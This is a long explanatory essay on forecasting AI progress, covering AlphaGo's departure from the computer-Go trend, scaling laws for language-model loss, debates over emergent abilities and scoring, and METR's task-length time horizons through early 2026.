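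From 2006 the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a position by playing it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counting the wins. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who developed the method and wrote the program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* he thought programs were still a decade or more away from beating top professionals.

Others expected it sooner. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage mentions that Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years, one year too early. In early 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, and Bowling said it would take five years at most. Nobody had surveyed experts systematically, so there is little evidence for the common claim that they were all taken by surprise.

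### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the program kept the Monte Carlo tree search of earlier Go programs and added two kinds of convolutional network, which treated the board as a 19-by-19 image.

The policy network estimates which moves are worth considering. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between people on an internet server, and it predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of it then trained against older versions of itself to win more often. With no search, this copy beat Pachi, the best open-source program, in 85% of games.

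The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself, and the problem almost disappeared.

During a game, AlphaGo explores the tree of possible moves thousands of times. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

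Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose move A has a P of 0.6 and the search has tried it five times, while move B has a P of 0.3 and is untried. The bonus u is proportional to 0.6/6, or 0.1, for A and to 0.3 for B. The search therefore tries B next, unless A's average result is high enough to make up the difference. The search starts with the moves the policy network rates most probable, but it also tries others.

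When AlphaGo reaches a new position in its search, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, an estimate of +0.4 and a lost playout give the position a score of −0.3. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even when Crazy Stone started with four extra stones. In October 2015 a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, a professional player and the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though Fan Hui won two of five faster informal games. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1.

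During that match, Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that a game against a truly superhuman player might look close to human observers until the machine won. He added that Lee's victory in the fourth game had at least partly undermined this idea.

### A decade ahead of what?

In January 2016, Yudkowsky called the Fan Hui result at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took the figure from DeepMind's paper, in which Silver and colleagues write only that people had believed such a win was at least a decade away. That is not a strong claim even about expectations, because two of the three works they cite for it date from 2000 and 2002, and anyone who said then that such a win was at least ten years away was right.

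The trend of one amateur rank a year gives a smaller number, a little over five years. In DeepMind's tests, Crazy Stone had an Elo rating of 1,929 and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui had 3,140. The paper equates one rank with about 230 points, so AlphaGo was 5.3 ranks ahead. The handicap games are consistent with this, since a program that usually wins after giving away four stones must be more than four stones stronger.

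There are arguments for both a larger and a smaller figure. Brundage notes that progress had slowed in the years before AlphaGo. At half a rank a year, the same lead would equal more than ten years, as Yudkowsky said. But other programmers were also adding neural networks by then. Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks within a few months, and an experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached seventh dan in January 2016, one rank above Crazy Stone.

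On Brundage's chart, Lee Sedol's level of play corresponded to a rating of around 3,500. If programs had improved steadily by 230 points a year from Crazy Stone's rating, they would have reached that level in 2022, about six years after AlphaGo beat Lee. Coulom's forecast was therefore too pessimistic even compared with the trend.

### Adjusting for hardware and effort

Brundage thought that much of the gap reflected DeepMind's resources. In *Modeling progress in AI* (2015), he had already argued that measures of AI progress should account for hardware and human effort. Most Go programs came from individuals, pairs or university groups, while AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people and far more computers. He would compare AlphaGo with a small team's program on a small machine only after correcting for both differences.

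The AlphaGo paper allows part of that correction, because DeepMind tested the same program on different amounts of hardware. The table shows AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 ordinary processors.

| Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | AlphaGo's rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years at 230 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 252 | 1.1 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 809 | 3.5 |
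| 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 961 | 4.2 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 1,008 | 4.4 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 1,211 | 5.3 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 1,239 | 5.4 |

Brundage points to the first row, where AlphaGo is only slightly better than its rivals and might not have beaten the newest version of Zen. By that comparison, nearly all of the leap came from hardware.

But the first row is a poor baseline, because with one graphics processor the networks were probably too slow to keep up with the rest of the program. Adding a second processor gained 557 points, while going from two to eight gained only 152, and going from eight to 280 gained 278. A machine with two processors was far from a supercomputer, yet it already had two thirds of the lead that AlphaGo took into the Fan Hui match.

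Another way to adjust for hardware is to estimate how much Crazy Stone would have gained from DeepMind's. Grace reports that doubling the hardware added around 100 points to Go programs, with smaller gains at higher levels. Going from 32 to 1,202 ordinary processors is about five doublings, which would have brought Crazy Stone to 2,450 at best. AlphaGo would still have been nearly 700 points, or three years, ahead. This estimate ignores the graphics processors, which Crazy Stone could not use.

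DeepMind's tests of the program with parts removed support the same conclusion. On the same machine, with eight graphics processors, removing the value network lowered the rating from 2,890 to 2,416, and removing the policy network instead lowered it to 2,077, so the losses cannot come from hardware.

So better methods probably account for somewhat more than half of the lead, and the computers used during play for the rest. Brundage's argument is stronger when applied to the resources used to develop those methods. Training the networks took 50 graphics processors about 29 days. Two programmers with two of these processors would have needed two years, even if they had got everything right the first time. The team also included experienced Go programmers, and nobody knows how to convert their work into rating points.

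The day before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage used the hardware figures to make a forecast. He extended the relationship between processors and rating to account for longer thinking time, and found that the extra time alone might bring AlphaGo to Lee's level. DeepMind had also been improving the program for five months, so he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

He also argued that the same methods would have failed on the computers of ten or twenty years earlier, and that if DeepMind had waited another ten or twenty years, it might have gone from amateur to superhuman play in one step. As with AlexNet, the size of the jump depended partly on how long people waited before trying the method seriously.

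### AlphaGo's successors

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* records that AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, in May 2017. That October DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. It won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee, using four of Google's specialised AI chips during play instead of 48. Brundage had wondered in 2016 how much AlphaGo owed to its collection of human games. AlphaGo Zero showed that those games were not essential, and that better methods could still greatly reduce the hardware needed during play.

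Yudkowsky saw this as further support for his view. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), which he wrote for MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, disputes the idea that no single laboratory will get far ahead if each new AI system needs many components that other groups also have. AlphaGo Zero was simple, yet nobody else could build it. He thought the reason was either Google's chips, which others could not freely get, or DeepMind's unusual skill in using known ideas. The first explanation is close to Brundage's.

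Although later Go programs played better on fewer chips, they were not cheaper to develop. An analysis by the AI company OpenAI, discussed in *On AI and Compute*, found that the computing used in the largest AI projects had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that also learned chess, used tens of thousands of times as much computing as AlexNet. Ordinary improvement in computers, at one doubling every 18 to 24 months, would have accounted for a six- to tenfold increase in the five years between them. Most of the rest came from people buying more chips, running them for longer and designing chips for neural networks, which Moravec's trend in computing per dollar could not have predicted.

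### When money causes the jump

In a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating AlphaGo's jump, and that rapid progress had been possible because people had previously invested so little in Go. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's reply to this kind of argument, which is that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go despite containing very little new technology. Playing strength did not improve smoothly, even though the underlying technology might have.

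He is right on the narrow question, but a jump caused by investment is still irregular progress for anyone who wants to know when a machine will do something. A professional Go player who planned a career on the assumption that programs would improve by one stone a year would have been wrong by about six years, even though the strength gained per dollar had been normal. IBM's spending had similarly brought the chess milestone forward.

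It is weaker evidence that AI advances through sudden insights, or that a similar leap will happen in a field where companies already spend heavily. A large company can enter a neglected field only once, and afterwards the gap between actual and possible spending is much smaller. People can also see such a gap in advance. Brundage mentions a meeting of game AI experts, about a year before AlphaGo's first victory, where those present generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go, though they could not tell from the ratings when a company would try.

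## Language models: smooth error curves and abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a passage. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats. Around 2020 researchers found that the error in these predictions falls smoothly as models grow. This let them fit a formula to the errors of small models and forecast the error of a much larger one. Earlier forecasts of progress in Go or image recognition had relied on a few ratings or contest results.

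### What the loss measures

Researchers call the error "loss". If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 100%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. The model's overall loss is the average over all the tokens in a large body of text.

A loss of 2 means the model is as uncertain as it would be if choosing among about 7.4 (e²) equally likely tokens. The loss can't reach zero, because nobody can be sure how a sentence beginning "She opened the door and saw" will end.

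### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When they gave each model a suitable size and enough text, the loss followed

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050,

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so it falls by 11%. The next tenfold increase buys another 11%. They had no theory to explain the formula and said that this made it hard to know when to trust it.

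Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a more detailed formula to over 400 training runs at DeepMind:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed computing budget, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text.

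The two teams disagreed about how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more text. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model about 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow equally, by a factor of 3.2. They attributed the disagreement partly to a training setting that Kaplan's team had kept the same for long and short runs, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. To test their answer, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. The smooth curve of 2020 therefore did not show the best results developers could get from their compute.

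The 2022 formula also contained errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published graph and found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published constants worse. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

The table applies it to Chinchilla and to a model with ten times the compute.

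| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens of text | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Loss that no model can avoid | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.0815 | 0.0546 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.0752 | 0.0493 |
| Total loss | 1.9739 | 1.9211 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 2.7%. The larger model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 6.8 equally likely tokens, down from 7.2. But the extra compute also removes a third of the avoidable loss, which is the part above the lowest loss any model could reach. The improvement therefore looks much larger when measured from that minimum than from zero.

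The original constants would have put the gain at 3.5%. Kaplan's formula gives 11% because it has no floor. An 11% cut would take Chinchilla's loss to 1.76, below the minimum that the corrected formula allows for any model, although the comparison is rough because the two teams used different texts. Kaplan's team knew that their curve had to flatten eventually. Formulas that fit the same range of small models about equally well can therefore give quite different predictions for large ones.

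### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

The best-known test of a scaling law came with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company trained small models by the same methods, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI then fitted the curve L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the compute and c is the floor, and extended it to predict GPT-4's final loss. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run. The final loss, measured on OpenAI's own code, was very close to the prediction.

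Extrapolating by a factor of 10,000 is impressive, but GPT-4 was a single model, and OpenAI had worked hard to make its training predictable. OpenAI also kept the model's size, data and compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Hoffmann formula more severely by fitting it to runs that used less compute and predicting runs that used more. The formula describes the complete data well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

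OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would succeed at short programming problems, a measure closer to a useful skill. It extrapolated from models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and divided the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. But the team left out the 15 hardest problems, and its method works only for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate.

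The company had no comparable forecast for the exam results that attracted public attention.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| US bar exam, out of 400 | 213 (about 10th percentile) | 298 (about 90th) |
| US biology olympiad semifinal, out of 150 | 43 (31st to 33rd) | 87 (99th or above) |
| AP English Literature, out of 5 | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10 school mathematics contest, out of 150 | 36 | 30 |
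| AMC 12 school mathematics contest, out of 150 | 30 | 60 |
| Codeforces programming contests, rating | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

Some of the leap on the bar exam comes from the percentile scale. GPT-4 scored 40% more points than GPT-3.5, and most human candidates score between the two models, so GPT-4 overtook most of them at once. The percentile scale doesn't explain why GPT-4 gained so much in law and biology but nothing in English literature, or why its score doubled on one school mathematics contest and fell on another. Loss is averaged over all kinds of text, so it doesn't show which subjects will improve.

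### How fast training compute and algorithms have grown

Forecasting loss requires forecasting compute, which depends on how much companies choose to spend. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months since the start of deep learning. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. The paper puts the total increase from 2014 to 2023 at about a millionfold.

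As in the first years after AlexNet, cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, cites 30% annual growth in the computing a dollar buys. Training compute grew fourfold a year, so about a threefold yearly increase had to come from larger budgets, longer runs and better use of the chips. The smooth loss curve therefore depends on spending decisions that the scaling law doesn't predict.

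Better algorithms also let developers reach the same loss with less compute. Using 231 models from 2012 to 2023, Ho's team estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year (range 1.8 to 6.3). Over ten years, the low end would compound to a factor of about 340 and the high end to about 100 million. The central estimate gives a factor of 22,000 for 2014 to 2023, but the researchers never directly observed that reduction between any two models in their data.

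One estimate attributes 60 to 95% of the fall in loss to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40% to better algorithms. Grace's split for chess was closer to half and half.

Other estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms vary just as widely. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that it was about fourfold, while his team's 2020 figure was 1.68-fold. The 2026 post disputes both the fourfold figure and Ho's. Its author, who says he is no expert, thinks the core training method has improved less than tenfold in total since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the adoption of the Transformer (the network design behind modern language models).

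His main objection is that an innovation's benefit can depend on scale. Suppose the Transformer is five times as efficient as the older design in small models and 50 times as efficient in large ones. If developers adopt it once and then just build larger models, the usual calculation shows a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, although nobody has improved them. Ho's team acknowledge that such dependence on scale is possible and that it weakens long extrapolations. The objection matters for forecasts that assume algorithms will keep improving at the old rate if spending stops growing, though it doesn't change how low the loss got.

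The post checks its account against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, while nanochat, seven years later, costs $73, about 600 times less. The post roughly attributes eightfold of this reduction to better training text, sixfold to cheaper hardware, fivefold to better training methods and 2.5-fold to running the hardware more efficiently. Excluding cheaper hardware, the reduction is about 100-fold, or slightly less than twofold a year, which is near the bottom of Ho's range.

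The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the best candidate for a sudden leap in this field. Ho's team estimate that it improved performance as much as a 7.2-fold increase in compute would have, with a range of 3.3 to 46. At their average rate of algorithmic progress, a 7.2-fold gain takes two years, and even a 46-fold gain takes less than four. Both are well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, although the average rate already includes the Transformer's own contribution. These figures may also understate its importance, because it gave developers a design that kept improving as they spent more.

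### Abilities that small models lack

Kaplan's team had warned that the smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. They compared the fall in loss to economic growth, which doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of apparent examples. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As compute grows, the score stays close to random guessing, then rises well above it.

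| Ability | Model family | Training compute at which it appeared (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Doing better than chance on MMLU | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering trick questions truthfully | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

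Abilities seem to appear suddenly partly because the models tested are far apart in compute. GPT-3 came in several sizes, and the largest used about 13 times the compute of the next one down. Four-digit addition appeared somewhere in that gap, and nobody can tell from these models whether it arrived all at once. If the compute used for the largest models doubles every six months, a 13-fold increase takes almost two years. So an ability that jumps between two neighbouring points on a graph of performance against compute could have improved fairly gradually over that time.

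The thresholds also depend on method. Wei's team report that models trained with only 9 × 10¹⁹ operations could benefit from writing out intermediate steps when adding eight-digit numbers, after some extra training in doing so. GPT-3 needed about 3,500 times as much compute for four- and five-digit sums without such training. The team say that the threshold is not a fixed property of an ability. Moravec's argument has the same problem, because the computing power needed for a skill isn't fixed either.

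### The effect of all-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that continuous measures show "smooth, continuous, predictable changes in model performance", while all-or-nothing measures show a leap.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each with the same chance of being right, and the answer counts as correct only if every step is right. The chance of a correct answer is then the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

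| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Ten-step answer right | Hundred-step answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 11% | almost never |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 35% | almost never |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 99% | 90% |

When accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, a gain of 15 percentage points, success on the ten-step problem rises by 49 points. Success on the hundred-step problem barely changes over that range, and nearly all of its rise comes after accuracy per step has passed 0.95. A researcher who recorded only complete answers to long problems would see years of failure followed by a breakthrough, but could have predicted the breakthrough by marking each step, because accuracy per step would have improved steadily throughout.

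Wei's team had already considered this explanation. They measured loss on six of the tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they called scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", because they also saw jumps on tasks where the model only chooses an answer from a list, so its score doesn't depend on getting a long chain of steps right.

Later experiments support that reservation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese test by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually. It also used the Brier score, the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the truth. On both measures, performance still improved abruptly once a model's loss fell below a certain level, so multiple-choice scoring can't be the whole cause.

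Chance can also decide whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks trained on addition with different random seeds, which determine their initial weights, among other things. It tested them on sums of a different length from those in training and scored each network by its loss on the worst-predicted token of the answer. This measure is continuous, but the results still fell into two clusters. If larger networks land in the better cluster more often, average performance will rise gradually with size, even though hardly any network falls between the clusters. A company that trains its largest model only once sees just one of the possible results.

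*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This is weaker evidence about useful skills, since a small model can change the words it produces without getting better at anything. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. That seems right, so forecasters should look at continuous measures first but can't rely on them for advance warning.

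A sudden jump can matter to users even when the scoring method completely explains it. Someone who asks for a tax calculation can't use one that is right in nine steps out of ten, and a program with one wrong line may not run. The all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for these users. Schaeffer's argument shows that such a jump may be foreseeable if someone measures accuracy on the individual steps beforehand.

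### Why predicting the loss does not settle the abilities

Forecasts based on per-step accuracy can still be far off. If a forecaster expects an accuracy of 0.95 per step and the true figure is 0.93 or 0.97, success on a ten-step problem will be 48% or 74% instead of 60%. On a hundred-step problem, it will be 0.07% or 4.8% instead of 0.6%. A small error in the smooth per-step measure becomes a large one in the success rate that users care about, and the relative error grows as tasks get longer.

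Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models assign to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong answer 0.15, while a larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35. The larger model assigns the right answer a higher probability but gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, and the overall loss doesn't provide that information.

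On some tasks, the trend has even reversed. OpenAI's report mentions a contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse. One was Hindsight Neglect, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones before GPT-4. Extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did much better.

Developers have also improved models in ways that the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 do not cover. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from learning to predict text. Further training on people's ratings of its answers made little difference to its multiple-choice scores, so in 2023 it was reasonable to concentrate on loss. Since 2024 developers have built reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more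 likely. The finished model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, and allowing it more steps often improves the answer.

Hoffmann's formula has terms for the size of the model and the amount of text, but none for practice at solving problems or time spent on an answer. Ho's estimates of algorithmic progress also exclude such methods, and the 2026 post puts them among the changes that are hard to express as efficiency at all. The ten-step example suggests how much they could matter. A model could learn to notice and fix half of its mistakes without lowering its loss on ordinary text. Its accuracy per step would then rise from 0.95 to 0.975, and its success rate would rise from 60% to 78% on ten-step problems and from 0.6% to 8% on hundred-step problems.

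However, the benefit of a reasoning method can depend on scale. Wei's team found that asking a model to write out its reasoning on mathematical word problems worked better than asking for the answer directly only in models trained with at least about 10²³ operations. Someone who tested the method on the models available in 2019 might reasonably have concluded that it didn't work.

With a known budget and a consistent training method, developers can forecast loss well, though less reliably the further they extrapolate. To forecast when a model will gain a particular ability, they also need to know what loss the ability requires, and they usually learn that only after some model has reached it. Given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame,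 and proposed trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, trained with eight times the compute, later managed the task without any major change of design. GPT-3's developers could have used Kaplan's formula to estimate such a model's loss, but not to predict that it would gain this ability.

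## The length of tasks AI can complete, 2019 to 2026

Most tests of AI models have a maximum score, and any trend in the scores ends when models get close to it. The best systems then all score so high that the test no longer separates them, which is called benchmark saturation. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, wanted a metric that could keep rising for years, as chess ratings do. It chose the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

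### Turning success rates into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested people and AI models on the same 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

| Task set | Number of tasks | Time a person needs | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four files |
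| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Solve an engineering problem in machine-learning research |

The human testers were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they spent 2,529 hours on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Nearly half of the human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench failed, and those don't count towards the length. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 HCAST tasks.

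Each model made about eight attempts at every task. METR then fitted a curve to each model's results, which gives the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β (log h − log t).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A fitting program finds the h and β that make the model's observed successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, x is zero and p is one half. If β is 1, a model with a 60-minute horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one. This is the Elo formula with a task in place of the opponent, except that METR sets a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans rather than by how often models fail it.

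The same curve gives the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that these 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing two-hour tasks on average, but its chance varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

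Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. The slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days.

### Shorter doubling times after 2024

METR (2026) revised the tasks in January, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. The new suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The table uses the new suite except for GPT-2, which METR tested only on the old one.

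| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
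| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The ranges are wide mainly because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. If METR happened to pick easy tasks, it would overestimate every model's horizon, so the slope of the trend is more reliable than any single value.

The slope itself depends on where the line starts and which tasks METR used.

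| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old values for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

GPT-4's horizon is about a third shorter on the new suite than on the old one, and GPT-5's is about 50% longer, which makes the trend line steeper. The change of tasks therefore explains part of the speed-up, but not all of it, because the doubling times in the old suite's column also get shorter from top to bottom. The difference matters a great deal to forecasters, because a doubling time of 207 days multiplies the horizon by 3.4 in a year, while one of 89 days multiplies it by 17.

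METR also found a mistake in its fitting program. A penalty term had made the success curves too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models. METR (2026) reported in March that the correction had shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour value for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the January values do not.

### A forecast for one year ahead

Suppose someone had extended the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025 to the release of Claude Opus 4.6, 346 days later.

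| Doubling time | Basis | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 240 days | Slow end of the 2025 paper's range | 2.7 hours |
| 207 days | The paper's main estimate | 3.2 hours |
| 166 days | Fast end of its range | 4.2 hours |
| 143 days | Its estimate from 2024 models alone | 5.3 hours |
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 estimate, models since 2024 | 14.8 hours |

METR measured 12 hours, almost two doublings more than the main estimate. Even the faster rate from the 2024 models gives less than half the measured value. The last row comes closest, but METR calculated that rate only weeks before Opus 4.6 came out, using models that already covered most of the year.

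Measured at the old rate, progress was about 13 months ahead of schedule, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. The series was also orderly, since each model in the table beat the one before it and the recent points lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale. That line was steeper than the one people had fitted. The trend itself changed while people were extrapolating it, whereas AlphaGo was a surprise because a single program left the trend.

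The 2025 paper had already noted that o3 lay above the long-run trend and that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had data on only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. Its central estimate was that AI would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in mid-2029. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, AI would reach that horizon in April 2028 at the old doubling time, or in January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days.

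People who knew the data well also guessed too low. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. On 5 March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative, even though she had set her median above the long-run trend to allow for a possible speed-up.

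### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results set only a weak upper limit on its horizon. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models, but that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

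METR's March analysis shows how far the result moves when an analyst makes a different choice.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Cap every task's length at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | About 8 hours, very uncertain |
| Use other reasonable success curves | Down to about 8 hours |
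| Leave out tasks that anyone can look up online | 7.2 hours |

The 9-hour result is odd because giving a model more successes shortens its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person a few minutes. Under METR's curve, a strong model should almost never fail such short tasks, so fitting these failures flattens the whole curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon shrinks.

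The public tasks matter because they include five from RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. It completed one of them on every attempt, a task Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, but a handful of tasks still adds nearly five hours to the estimate.
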